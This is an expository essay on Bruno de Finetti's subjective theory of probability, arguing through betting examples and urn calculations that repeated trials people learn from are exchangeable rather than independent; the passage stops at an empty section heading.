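# Exchangeability versus stochastic independence: de Finetti on repeated trials

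## Probability as a person's opinion about single events

Statisticians usually treat repeated trials of the same kind, such as successive tosses of one coin, as independent, meaning that learning the results of some tosses does not change the probability of the others. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) thought this description was wrong for the cases in which statisticians most often use it. In his view, a probability is one person's uncertain opinion, and someone who expects to learn about later tosses from earlier ones does not consider the tosses independent. He replaced independence with a weaker judgement, exchangeability, under which the order of successes and failures does not affect the probability of a sequence.

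De Finetti never attended a course in probability. According to Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996), in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, he came to the subject around 1925 through a biologist's paper on heredity. He then worked at Italy's central statistical institute, became an actuary for an insurer in Trieste in 1931, and later held chairs in Trieste and Rome. He presented results on exchangeable events at a congress in Bologna in 1928, and by 1931 he had nearly finished a theory of probability as personal opinion. He brought the two subjects together in lectures in Paris, which Galavotti (1991), in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, dates to 1935. In the printed version, *La prévision* (1937), he builds probability from one person's betting prices and then considers what such a person can learn from repeated trials.

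### Prices and coherence

Suppose a ticket pays a sum S if an event E occurs and nothing otherwise. A person's probability for E, written P(E), is the number p for which that person would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for pS. For example, if S is 100 euros and E is rain in London tomorrow, someone whose probability for E is 0.3 would buy or sell the ticket for 30 euros.

A person who must be willing to either buy or sell a bet at the price he names does best to name the price he believes is fair. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, imagines a Mr B who names the price and a psychologist, Ms A, who then chooses the stake. She may choose a negative stake, which makes Mr B the seller instead of the buyer. He would name a low price if he knew he would be buying and a high one if he knew he would be selling, but he has to name it before he knows which. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014),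 in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, give the remaining terms: Mr B may not refuse to price an event, he must accept every bet that Ms A then proposes, and the sums stay small so that the effect of a win or loss on his fortune does not affect the price.

De Finetti knew that people's opinions are rarely this exact. He regarded the precise number as a fiction, like those anyone accepts when applying mathematics to measured quantities. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who had reached much the same theory independently in 1926, worried that people may not bother to think when the stakes are very small. Gillies answers that a stake can be small compared with a person's savings and still large enough to hold their attention. De Finetti had his students price the results of Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in, who nearly always did best.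 Late in life he gave up betting as the foundation and preferred scoring rules, which grade a forecaster's stated probabilities against what happens. The case against independence does not depend on betting, because it requires only that opinions be expressed as numbers that obey the laws of probability.

Those laws come from coherence, the condition that no set of bets at a person's prices would make that person sure to lose. Suppose Mr B prices rain tomorrow at 0.6 and no rain at 0.5. Ms A sells him a ticket on each outcome that pays 100 euros if it wins. He pays 110 euros for the two tickets and gets 100 back, since exactly one wins, so he loses 10 euros whether or not it rains. If his prices were 0.5 and 0.4, he would also lose 10 euros, because Ms A would buy both tickets from him for 90 euros and collect 100. He avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to 1.

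The same reasoning works for any finite list of events of which exactly one must happen, and it gives the addition law of probability. More generally, prices are coherent if and only if they satisfy all the axioms of probability, a result that Gillies calls the Ramsey–De Finetti theorem. To prove the "if" half, we can weight Ms A's gain in each case by the probability implied by Mr B's prices. When his prices satisfy the axioms, the weighted gains add up to zero, so she cannot gain in every case.

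### Bets that both sides cancel

An account of learning from experience also needs conditional probability. The conditional probability of E given F, written P(E | F), is the price a person would now quote for a ticket on E that will be refunded if F does not occur. Cifarelli and Regazzini report that de Finetti thought of "E given F" as having three possible values: true if both events occur, false if F occurs without E, and void if F does not occur.

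Coherence ties this price to the ordinary ones by the multiplication law,

P(E and F) = P(E | F) × P(F).

Numbers show why. Let Mr B price F at 0.5 and E given F at 0.6. The law then requires a price of 0.3 for both events together, but he names 0.4. Ms A arranges three trades:

- He buys from her, for 40 euros, a ticket that pays 100 if both E and F occur.
- He sells her, for 60 euros, a ticket that pays 100 if E occurs, with the bet cancelled if F fails.
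- He sells her, for 30 euros, a ticket that pays 60 if F occurs.

He starts 50 euros up. If both events occur, he collects 100 euros and pays out 160. If F occurs without E, he collects nothing and pays out 60. If F does not occur, he hands back the 60 euros for the cancelled bet. In each case he pays out 60 euros net against his initial 50, so he loses 10 euros whatever happens. If he had priced the pair of events below 0.3, Ms A would have reversed all the trades.

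### How much coherence leaves open

For one event on its own, every price from 0 to 1 is coherent. Two people with the same evidence can therefore give different probabilities without either making a logical mistake. De Finetti (1951), in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, says that probability corresponds to "the effective personal belief of anyone", and drops the aim of a single rational answer. He also rejects equal probabilities as the neutral choice for someone who knows nothing. He writes that assigning them is as definite an opinion as any other, and that a person who has not heard the temperature does not therefore believe it is zero degrees.

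Fixing the prices of several tickets can still leave the price of a related one open. Capotorti, Lad and Sanfilippo (2017), in *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions*, consider two events, either, both or neither of which may occur. If a person prices one at 0.7 and the other at 0.2, any price from 0.10 to 0.50 is coherent for a ticket that pays if both events occur or both fail. Someone who also judges the events independent must price that ticket at 0.38, which is 0.7 × 0.2 plus 0.3 × 0.8. The judgment of independence is a further opinion that the first two prices do not imply.

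The theory allows almost any opinion. That is easy to object to, but it is useful for repeated trials because the mathematics alone never implies independence. Anyone who assumes independence is making a judgement that needs a reason.

### Events and trials

In de Finetti's usage, an event is a single thing that either happens or does not. Flaminio and colleagues stress that it must also be well defined, so that people betting on it agree in advance on what will count as its happening and can settle the bet. Entropic Thoughts' *What Is Probability?*, a summary of de Finetti's 1974 treatise, points out that "Bob wins the lottery" is not well defined, since it leaves open which draw is meant and whether a share in a group's ticket counts. De Finetti's preface to the treatise, partly reproduced in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, also applies probability to past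 events that someone failed to notice or has forgotten. If a coin has already landed under somebody's hand, a person who has not looked can still assign a probability to heads.

The tenth toss of a coin is one event and the eleventh is another. Each event can occur or fail to occur only once, so de Finetti speaks of "trials of a phenomenon" and never of "repetitions of the same event". Trials are events that a person chooses to group together as similar. Any two tosses differ in countless ways, from the height of the throw to the time of day, and only someone who judges those differences irrelevant will assign both tosses the same probability.

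Talk of one event that repeats itself suggests that the event has a single probability, which a long run of repetitions reveals. Some mathematicians defined the probability of an event as the limit of its frequency in an infinite sequence of trials. De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, replied that people care about the first thousand trials, or the first million, and that changing the results of any finite number of trials leaves the limit the same. For example, if infant mortality in a country falls steadily towards zero, the limiting frequency of deaths before the age of one, taken over all children in order of birth, is zero. An insurer who used that figure to set this year's premiums would underestimate the current risk.

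A defender of the limiting-frequency definition can answer that the sequence should contain only trials with the same probability. But this requirement already refers to the probability of a single trial, which the definition was supposed to do without. The objection seems to show that a limiting frequency cannot stand in for the probability of the next trial, though it does not rule out objective chances of some other kind.

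### What "independent" can mean

Three different ideas share the word, and much of the dispute over repeated trials comes from sliding between them.

Events are *logically* independent when every combination of them is possible, regardless of anyone's opinion about how probable they are. Two tosses of a coin are logically independent, since the results can be heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads or tails-tails. A four and a six on the same throw of a die are not, because each excludes the other.

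Two events are *causally* independent when neither influences the other. A person who calls them causally independent is making a claim about how the world works, and can be wrong.

*Stochastic* independence belongs to an opinion. Two events are stochastically independent for a person whose probability for one stays the same on learning the result of the other, or in symbols

P(E₂ | E₁) = P(E₂).

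Put this into the multiplication law and it becomes the product formula that textbooks use as the definition:

P(E₁ and E₂) = P(E₁) × P(E₂).

The two forms are equivalent as long as P(E₁) is not zero. For three events to be independent, the product formula has to hold for every pair and also for all three together, and the pairwise conditions do not guarantee the last one. Suppose a person gives each of the four results of two coin tosses a probability of 1/4. Let E₁ be heads on the first toss, E₂ heads on the second, and E₃ the event that the tosses match. Each event has probability 1/2 and each pair has probability 1/4, so the formula holds for every pair. But all three occur together with probability 1/4, where the formula would give 1/8. Knowing only the first toss, or only whether the tosses match, does not help the person guess the second toss, but knowing both determines it.

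De Finetti insisted that independence in this sense is subjective, "depending on the chosen opinion". Two people can agree on every physical fact about how a coin's tosses affect one another and still disagree about whether the tosses are independent, because seeing the result of one toss would change one person's probability for the next but not the other's.

A lack of causal influence between trials does not justify multiplying their probabilities, though people often treat it as if it did. Capotorti and colleagues give the example of several radiologists who examine the same lung X-ray for signs of asbestosis, each without knowing what the others have concluded. No verdict can have influenced another, but someone waiting for the results would learn from the first verdict what to expect of the second, since both radiologists are looking at the same film. Capotorti and colleagues say the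 difference between P(E₂) and P(E₂ | E₁) measures how learning E₁ would change a person's opinion about E₂, not any effect of E₁ on E₂. Conversely, two machines may share a faulty power line, and a person who has never heard of the line may coherently judge their breakdowns independent.

### Identical trials and mixtures

The standard model of repeated trials adds equal probabilities to stochastic independence. Trials are *iid*, independent and identically distributed, for a person who judges them independent and gives every one of them the same probability θ of success. The probability of any particular string of n results with k successes is then

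θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If θ is 0.6, the string success, success, failure has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.144. Someone with this opinion would pay 60 euros for a ticket that pays 100 euros if the tenth trial is a success, even after nine failures in a row.

A *mixture* is a weighted average of several such assignments of probability, with weights that add up to 1. In the X-ray example, suppose a person knows that the patient has asbestosis but has not seen the film, and thinks the shadow on it is equally likely to be plain or faint. In either case the person would treat the readers' verdicts as iid, with a probability of a positive diagnosis of 0.9 if the shadow is plain and 0.3 if it is faint. The person's opinion is then a mixture of these two assignments, each with weight 1/2.

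Under that average, each reader has a probability of 0.6 of making a positive diagnosis. The probability that two given readers both make one is half of 0.81 plus half of 0.09, which is 0.45. The product formula gives 0.36, so the verdicts are not independent under the average, although they are under each of the two assignments. After one positive verdict, the probability of a second rises from 0.6 to 0.45/0.6, or 0.75.

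## Why trials we learn from are not judged independent

In the X-ray example, each radiologist's verdict is a clue to how clear the shadow is, so it changes what a person expects of the next verdict. De Finetti thought that most series of repeated trials are like this. In the third chapter of *La prévision*, he discusses a coin of irregular appearance. Someone who picks up a bent coin may not know which side it favours, and may therefore give heads a probability of 0.5. If seventeen of the first twenty tosses land heads, few people would still give heads a probability of 0.5 on the twenty-first, but anyone who judged the tosses independent, each with probability 0.5, would have to.

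### The argument

The case against calling such trials independent comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A probability is one person's opinion about a single event, given what that person knows.
2. To judge trials independent is to hold that no result of some of them would change one's probability for any other.
3. People who repeat an experiment usually expect the early results to change their probabilities for the later ones.
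4. Those people therefore do not judge the trials independent.

The conclusion follows because judging trials independent means holding that no result would change one's opinion about the others, so a single possible result that would change it is enough to rule independence out. A person who would ignore the first five tosses of the bent coin, but would change the price after fifty heads in a row, already does not judge the tosses independent.

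In the 1951 paper, de Finetti replied to the British statistician Maurice Kendall, who had found no satisfactory account of what independence means. De Finetti wrote that where statisticians speak of an event with a constant unknown probability, there is "no constancy of probability and no independence". *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) makes the same argument about random sampling. If the observations are independent, the probability of the next one given all the earlier ones is the same as its original probability, so the earlier ones don't help predict it. They would be irrelevant only to someone who already knew the success rate θ.

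### An urn with two possible compositions

An urn holds ten balls, either seven white and three black or three white and seven black, and a person gives each composition a probability of 1/2. Somebody draws a ball, shows it, puts it back and shakes the urn before drawing again. If the person knew that seven balls were white, the probability of drawing white would be 0.7 each time, whatever the earlier results. If they knew that three were white, it would be 0.3.

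The probability that the first ball is white is the average of the two figures:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5.

For white on both of the first two draws, the person averages the squares:

0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.29.

By the multiplication law, the probability of a second white after a first is 0.29/0.5, or 0.58. The probability of three whites in a row is 0.5 × 0.343 + 0.5 × 0.027, or 0.185, so the probability of a third white after two is 0.185/0.29, or about 0.64.

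We can also get these numbers by tracking how the person's opinion about the urn's composition changes. A white ball is more probable if the urn holds seven of them, so drawing one raises the probability of that composition from 0.5 to 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. The probability that the next ball is white is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, which is again 0.58.

| Draws so far | Probability that seven balls are white | Probability that the next ball is white |
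|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| White | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| White, white | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| White, white, white | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Black | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| White, black | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The probability of drawing another white ball never exceeds 0.7, however many have appeared, because the person has ruled out any urn with more than seven white balls. After one white and one black, the probability returns to 0.5. So some sets of results leave the person's opinion unchanged, even though the draws are not independent.

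Now suppose someone opens the urn before the first draw and tells the person that seven balls are white. The person's probability of white is then 0.7 on every draw, even after ten blacks in a row. The draws have become independent for this person because the person's information has changed, although the urn, the balls and the way of drawing have not.

The difference between the two cases can be large when a bet covers many draws. Someone who treated the draws as independent, each with probability 0.5, would give ten whites in a row a probability of about 0.001. Someone unsure of the composition would give it about 0.014, fourteen times as much. An insurer with the same uncertainty that used the lower figure to price cover against ten whites would charge far too little by its own beliefs about the urn. Entropic Thoughts warns that assuming independence can be harmful when people know little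 about how events depend on one another, and that this is often so where the stakes are highest.

### Dependence without influence

The first white ball matters because it is evidence about what the urn contains. As with the radiologists, the draws cannot affect one another, since someone puts the ball back and shakes the urn. The calculation of 0.58 did not assume any influence between draws.

The same calculation works backwards in time. Suppose the person is out of the room for the first draw and sees only the second, which is white. The probability that the first ball was white is now 0.29/0.5, which is again 0.58. The second draw could not have influenced the first, so draws can be dependent in this sense without one influencing the other.

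People tend to infer that trials are independent when the trials don't influence one another. Capotorti and colleagues trace this habit to an older idea of probability as a feature of nature that people can only estimate. On this view, a shift in probability from 0.5 to 0.58 suggests that something in the urn has changed. But if a probability is a person's opinion, it can change simply because that person has seen another ball.

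### Independence given the composition

The draws are independent given the composition, and we relied on this when squaring 0.7 and 0.3. But the person does not know the composition, so their opinion is a mixture over the possible compositions. Under that mixture the draws are not independent, just as the X-ray verdicts were not.

This happens whenever the person has any doubt about θ, the share of white balls. The probability of two whites is the average of θ² over the compositions the person thinks possible, but independence would require it to equal the square of the average of θ. The first quantity exceeds the second by the variance of θ, which is the average squared distance of θ from its mean. In the example, both compositions lie 0.2 from the mean of 0.5, so the variance is 0.04, the gap between 0.29 and 0.25. A variance is zero only when a single value has all the weight, so the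 person can judge the draws independent only by being certain of θ.

The objector may reply that the composition is a fact about the urn, so the probability given the composition is the real one and the average merely reflects ignorance. De Finetti's 1974 treatise has a relevant example, retold by Entropic Thoughts. An urn holds 100 balls in unknown proportions, and somebody gives white a probability of 0.5. One critic says the true probability is the number of white balls divided by 100. Another has heard how many whites turned up in 1,000 earlier draws and proposes that frequency. A third wants to know where each ball lies and whether the person drawing tends to reach for the top or the bottom. If a mechanical device drew the ball instead, someone who knew the starting positions could in principle calculate the result, and would then give white a probability of either 1 or 0.

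De Finetti concluded that none of these figures is the true probability, since each belongs to a different state of information. If we call the composition the real basis of probability because it is a fact, we should say the same of the positions of the balls, and then every real probability is 0 or 1. Unlike the positions, the composition stays the same from draw to draw, which makes it convenient to calculate with, but the person still doesn't know what it is.

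Much of the confusion comes from leaving out the words "given the composition". Entropic Thoughts states in a footnote that coin flips are independent by definition, then adds that past flips can inform someone who does not know the coin's bias. Both remarks can be correct, but only if the first means "independent given the bias". Someone who does not know the bias but drops this condition and multiplies the probabilities contradicts their own opinion, because they are treating past flips as uninformative.

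### "Constant but unknown probability"

De Finetti objected to each part of the way statisticians usually describe the bent coin. They say that its tosses are independent trials with a constant but unknown probability of heads, and that the purpose of tossing it is to estimate that probability.

If a probability is a person's own opinion, then to de Finetti it makes no sense to call it "unknown". He wrote in 1951 that a belief "cannot be unknown to oneself". The person is missing a fact, such as the composition of the urn, and people can price a ticket without knowing every relevant fact. Entropic Thoughts gives the example of a team that has reached a quarter-final before anyone knows its opponent. A person can find their probability of a win by multiplying the probability of beating each possible opponent by the probability of meeting that opponent, then adding the results. They don't have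 to call the probability unknown because it depends on the opponent.

Before the first draw from the two-composition urn, the probability of white is 0.5 for the tenth draw as well as the first, so in that sense it is constant along the series. When de Finetti denies that the probability is constant, he means that it changes as the results come in. The probability of white on the next draw moves to 0.58, to 0.64, or back to 0.5. The share of white balls in the urn stays fixed throughout, but the person would adopt it as a probability only after learning it.

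If the probability of the next draw changes with the results, the draws are not independent. The usual description combines the independence judged by someone who knows θ with the uncertainty of someone who does not, and no one person can hold both opinions at once.

Independence rules out learning from past trials even when every trial has the same probability of success, as the bent coin showed. Serafino (2016), in *On the de Finetti's representation theorem*, correctly observes that independence alone rules out such learning, but then says that if the trials are also identically distributed, we can learn from them by using the relative frequency of successes. That frequency is useful only to someone who has not settled on a value of θ, and for that person the draws are not independent.

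Serafino is describing ordinary statistical practice, in which θ is a fixed number and the statistician estimates it by the share of successes. After seventeen heads in twenty tosses, the estimate is 0.85, and the statistician uses it as the probability of heads on the next toss. After three heads in twenty, it would have been 0.15. The probability the statistician gives to heads on the twenty-first toss therefore depends on the results of the first twenty, whatever the statistician calls the model.

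De Finetti also thought the description was awkward for frequentists, who define probability by frequency. He complained in 1951 that they give probability a meaning only for a large collection of trials, yet the phrase "constant probability" assigns one to each trial. A frequentist can answer that the phrase is shorthand for facts about the whole series. On this reading, the tosses are independent if, for example, the long-run frequency of heads is the same after heads as after tails. This is a reasonable meaning of "independent", but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know the frequency decide what to expect of the next toss, and people usually toss the coin to learn that frequency.

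Someone who believes in objective chances can therefore reject the first premise and still accept much of the conclusion. They may say that the coin has a fixed chance of landing heads and that the tosses are independent with respect to that chance. They will still need a second set of probabilities to make predictions while the chance is unknown, and under those probabilities the tosses are dependent. They will not accept de Finetti's further view that the predictive probabilities are the only ones.

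### Planning to change one's mind

The second premise, though it looks like a definition, leaves a gap in the argument. A person quotes the conditional probability P(E₂ | E₁) now, as the price of a refundable ticket, but the argument uses it as the price the person will quote later, after learning that E₁ has occurred. These prices could differ. For example, Mr B might insist that the draws from the urn are independent and price every refundable ticket on white at 0.5, yet plan to raise his price to 0.58 if the first ball is white.

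If Ms A knows of this plan, she can make money from it. Before the first draw she makes two trades:

- She pays him 50 euros for a ticket that pays 100 if the second ball is white, on which he will refund her money if the first ball is black.
- She pays him 4 euros for a ticket that pays 8 if the first ball is black.

If the first ball is black, he refunds the 50 euros and pays her 8, so she gains 4. If it is white, he now values a ticket on a second white ball at 58 euros, and she sells hers back to him at that price. She has paid 54 euros and received 58, so she gains 4 again. Mr B loses either way because he has quoted two prices for the same bet. To avoid the loss, he must quote 0.58 for the refundable ticket from the start, which means admitting that he does not judge the draws independent.

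De Finetti (1974), in *Bayesianism*, likewise treats probabilities as degrees of belief that must change coherently as a person's information changes. The trades depend on Mr B having a plan that Ms A can discover, but people also change their minds in ways they never planned. Someone may sincerely judge a coin's tosses independent, see forty heads in a row, and decide that the judgement was a mistake. Ms A could not have set up her trades against this person in advance. But this person did not expect to learn anything from the tosses, so the third premise is not true of them and the argument does not apply to their original opinion.

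### Do people who repeat trials expect to learn?

The third premise is a claim about people, and its support comes mostly from their reasons for running experiments. Capotorti and colleagues argue that we run experiments because we are uncertain what will happen and want to learn about the later trials from the earlier ones. On their account, people do not regard "random experiments" under "identical conditions" as independent, although textbooks offer them as the model case of independence. A hospital gives a new drug to twenty patients to decide whether to give it to the next hundred. If its doctors judged the patients' recoveries independent, with a probability fixed beforehand, they would have no reason to look at the results before deciding.

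A researcher who learns about the urn's composition must also change their opinion of later draws, even if they only want to estimate θ and have no interest in the next trial. Drawing a white ball makes it more probable that the urn holds seven white balls, and so makes white more probable on every later draw. An opinion about θ that had no consequences for any observable trial would be hard to test or bet on.

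Some people repeat trials for reasons other than learning, and independence may describe their opinions perfectly well. Two football captains toss a coin to decide who kicks off, and do not keep a record for the next match. Someone who has looked inside the urn may still draw from it, perhaps to share out prizes, without expecting to learn anything from the draws.

A well-tested die is a harder case. After careful measurements and thousands of throws have indicated that a die is fair, one more six seems to teach people nothing. Suppose a person assigns a probability of 0.999 to the die being fair and 0.001 to its being loaded so that it lands six half the time. Within each hypothesis, the person treats the throws as iid.

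The probability of a six on the first throw is then 0.1670. After one six it rises to 0.1677, too small a change to show in an ordinary bet. After five sixes in a row it is 0.23, and after ten it is 0.49, because by then the person is almost sure that the die is loaded. If the throws give the usual mixture of faces instead, the person's suspicion fades and the probability settles close to 1/6.

Independence is an excellent approximation to the person's opinion over any ordinary run of throws, so someone working out the odds in a board game can multiply probabilities. The approximation fails for surprising results, such as the ten sixes, which would make a person look at the die again. A person judges the throws strictly independent only if, after any number of sixes, they would still give a six probability 1/6 on the next throw.

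### How strong the conclusion is

Judging trials independent can still be coherent. A person may judge the tosses of a bent coin independent, price heads at 0.5 each time, and keep that price even after a thousand heads. If the person's other prices are consistent with these, Ms A can't construct a set of bets that is sure to win against them.

Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, points out that assumptions such as independence restrict a person's beliefs about reality and are not properties of reality, so it is a mistake to call them true or false. However, a claim that somebody holds a particular opinion can be false. A statistician who states that the trials are independent, then uses the results to revise the forecast, has misreported their own opinion. De Finetti's argument shows only that the statistician has made this error, but the error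 matters whenever someone multiplies the probabilities and relies on the product.

The conclusion also leaves open how the trials depend on one another. A gambler who thinks that black is "due" after a run of whites does not judge the draws independent either, but lowers the probability of white, whereas the person with the two-composition urn raises it. Someone drawing cards from a pack without putting them back also lowers the probability of red after each red card, with good reason. To learn from trials as experimenters usually intend, a person needs a more definite opinion than "not independent". The urn suggests what that opinion might be, since white followed by black has the same probability there as black followed by white (0.21).

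## What exchangeability means

In the urn with two possible compositions, the order of the colours does not affect the probability of longer series either. For two whites followed by a black, the person averages 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, which gives 0.105. A different order only rearranges the factors in each product, so white-black-white and black-white-white have the same probability. The person therefore learns from the number of white balls and ignores their order.

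### The missing premise

To get from "not independent" to an opinion like the one about the urn, we must also assume that the person sees no reason to expect the successes early, late, alternating or in any other particular order.

Betting prices make this premise easier to examine. Suppose a hospital gives a new drug to ten patients in turn and announces that six recovered, without saying which. There are 210 ways to pick six patients out of ten. Ms A offers a doctor two tickets. One pays if the first six patients recovered and the last four did not, and the other pays if the six were patients 1, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10. If the doctor accepts the premise, both tickets are worth 1/210 of the payout. The second ticket covers only one particular jumble, so it is worth no more than the first, even though six recoveries in a row may look less probable than a jumble.

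According to Cifarelli and Regazzini, de Finetti argued that the correct way to express "repeating an observation under the same conditions" in probabilities is to make the order of successes and failures irrelevant. The doctor can treat the order as irrelevant without believing that the ten patients are alike. They differ in age, weight and much else, but the doctor may know nothing that links these differences to a patient's place on the list.

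The words "sees no reason" need care, because de Finetti denied that ignorance is enough to make probabilities equal. Poirier quotes the claim, from a textbook by Gelman and colleagues, that in practice "ignorance implies exchangeability". This seems too strong, because the relevant ignorance is about which trial is which. Someone who knows nothing about a distant city may still expect its wet days to come in spells, and would then give five wet days followed by five dry ones a higher probability than ten days that alternate between wet and dry. If somebody shuffled the daily records and removed the dates, the same person would probably judge the records exchangeable.

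Even then, the equal probabilities are the person's own judgement. In the preface to his 1974 treatise, partly reproduced in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, de Finetti criticises the view that physical symmetry obliges people to assign equal probabilities. He asks, "But which symmetry?" and says that a symmetry matters to someone's probabilities only if it leads that person to make them equal.

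### The definition

A person judges N trials *exchangeable* if, for every K from 0 to N, they assign the same probability to all orderings of K successes and N − K failures.

The number of these orderings is N!/(K!(N − K)!), written C(N, K). They exclude one another, and together they make up the event that exactly K trials succeed, so by the addition law each has probability

P(S_N = K) / C(N, K).

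For example, someone who gives a probability of 0.3 to exactly two successes in three trials must give 0.1 to each of the three orderings.

The definition does not restrict the probabilities of the different totals, except that they must add up to 1. Two doctors can both judge the recoveries exchangeable even if one expects about half of the patients to recover and the other expects the drug to cure either nearly everyone or nearly no one.

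Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, describes a lottery that can match any exchangeable opinion a person has about ten trials. There are eleven urns of ten balls each, with no white balls in the first, one in the second, and so on up to ten. An urn is chosen, with probability P(S₁₀ = K) for the one with K white balls, and its balls are drawn at random, one at a time, until it is empty. This lottery gives every sequence of results the same probability as the person does.

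### Two equivalent conditions

In *La prévision*, de Finetti gives two other conditions that amount to the same judgement:

- For every number n, any n trials have the same probability of all succeeding, whichever n trials the person picks.
- The probability that a further trial succeeds depends only on how many successes and failures the person has seen. It makes no difference which trials produced them or which trial the person is now asked about.

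The case of two trials shows why the definition and the first condition agree. Write S for a success and F for a failure. The first trial succeeds in the sequences SS and SF, and the second succeeds in SS and FS. The two trials therefore have the same probability of success exactly when SF and FS have the same probability.

For three trials, let q₁ be the probability that any one trial succeeds, q₂ the probability that any two both succeed, and q₃ the probability that all three succeed. The first two trials both succeed in SSS and SSF, so SSF has probability q₂ − q₃. The same subtraction for the other pairs shows that SFS and FSS also have this probability. A similar calculation shows that each sequence with one success has probability q₁ − 2q₂ + q₃. In the two-composition urn, q₁ is 0.5, q₂ is 0.29 and q₃ is 0.185, so both formulas give 0.105.

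Conversely, suppose all orderings with the same number of successes are equally probable. Any two trials both succeed in SSS and in one of the three sequences with two successes, so every pair has the same probability of both succeeding.

The condition on counts takes a different argument. Suppose a person's predictions depend only on the counts, and compare SSF with SFS. The person can work out either probability by imagining that they learn about the successes first and the failure last. For SSF, this means learning the results of trials 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and for SFS, the results of trials 1, 3 and 2. In both cases the person multiplies the same factors:

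- the probability of a success when they have seen nothing
- the probability of a success after one success
- the probability of a failure after two successes.

The two sequences therefore have the same probability. The method works for any number of trials, because one can always put the successes first.

Conversely, if order makes no difference, the probability of a success after S then F is P(SFS) divided by P(SFS) + P(SFF). After F then S, it is P(FSS) divided by P(FSS) + P(FSF). These probabilities are equal because P(SFS) = P(FSS) and P(SFF) = P(FSF).

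### How many numbers an opinion needs

Exchangeability also makes it practical to state an opinion about a long series. Ten trials have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of results. Someone who wants to give each sequence its own probability must supply 1,023 numbers, and the last follows because the probabilities add up to 1. If they judge the trials exchangeable, they need only ten numbers, because the total number of successes has eleven possible values and the probabilities of ten of them fix the eleventh. Poirier points out that they could instead state the probability that one chosen trial succeeds, that two chosen trials both succeed, and so on up to ten.

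| Judgement about the trials | 3 trials | 10 trials | 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 7 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| Independent, with possibly different probabilities | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Exchangeable | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| iid | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Independence alone reduces the work as much as exchangeability does, since either assumption leaves ten numbers to specify. Under independence, these are separate probabilities for the ten trials, and no result can change any of them. Exchangeability gives every trial the same probability at the start, and the ten numbers determine both that probability and how the person will revise it after any set of results.

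All ten numbers concern events a person can observe and bet on. For example, the doctor can price a bet on exactly six recoveries among the ten patients without mentioning an unknown success rate.

### Testing the definition on urns

The iid model satisfies the definition because θᴷ(1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᴷ depends on the number of successes and not on their order. Independent trials with unequal probabilities are not exchangeable. If someone judges two trials independent and gives success a probability of 0.8 on the first and 0.2 on the second, then success followed by failure has probability 0.64, while failure followed by success has probability 0.04. Exchangeability is therefore a weaker judgement than iid, but independence does not imply it. Trials are iid for a person exactly when that person judges them both independent and exchangeable.

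Draws without replacement are exchangeable but not independent. Suppose an urn holds five white and five black balls, which are drawn one at a time and not put back. The first ball is white with probability 1/2. If it is white, four of the remaining nine balls are white, so the probability that the second ball is white falls to 4/9. If the first ball is black, that probability rises to 5/9.

Now compare the orderings of two whites and a black:

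- white, white, black: 5/10 × 4/9 × 5/8
- white, black, white: 5/10 × 5/9 × 4/8
- black, white, white: 5/10 × 5/9 × 4/8.

In each line the numerators are 5, 5 and 4 in some order and the denominators are the same, so each product is 5/36. For someone who has not seen any of the draws, the tenth ball is as likely to be white as the first.

Each draw changes the contents of the urn and so influences the next, which makes the trials causally dependent. Yet the order of the results does not affect their probability. Exchangeability, like stochastic independence, describes a person's opinion, and it does not require the trials to be causally independent.

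The correlation between two trials is zero when they are independent, and no exchangeable opinion about ten trials can make it more negative than this one does. Negative correlation makes the total number of successes vary less, and here the total is fixed because ten draws always produce five whites. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, note that nobody can extend such an opinion to further exchangeable trials once the urn is empty. This limit matters for de Finetti's representation theorem.

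*Pólya's urn* has the opposite kind of dependence. The urn starts with one white and one black ball, and after each draw the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. The first ball is white with probability 1/2. If it is, the urn then holds two white balls and one black, so the probability of a second white is 2/3.

Each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn, so the factors for any sequence of two whites and a black again have the same numerators, though their order may differ. White-white-black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, and white-black-white has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4. Both equal 1/12, as does the probability of black-white-white.

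Draws can all have the same probability of being white without being exchangeable. Suppose the rule is changed slightly, so that after each draw somebody puts the ball back and adds one of the *other* colour. The new rule is symmetric between white and black, so every draw still has a probability of 1/2 of being white. But white-white-black now has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4, or 1/8, while white-black-white has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 2/4, or 1/6, even though both sequences contain two whites and one black.

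| How the draws are made | White on a given draw | Second white after a first | White, white, black | White, black, white | Black, white, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of each colour, with replacement (iid) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Five of each colour, without replacement | 1/2 | 4/9 | 5/36 | 5/36 | 5/36 |
| Pólya's urn | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Adding a ball of the other colour | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

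The urn with the altered rule also shows why de Finetti's condition on counts has to cover any further trial, not just the next one. After two whites and a black, in any order, this urn holds two white balls and three black ones, so the probability of white on the next draw depends only on the counts. But a person who has seen only a white first draw gives white a probability of 1/3 on the second draw and 5/12 on the third. Both predictions are based on the same counts, one white and no blacks, so they would be equal if the draws were exchangeable.

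### Different mechanisms, one opinion

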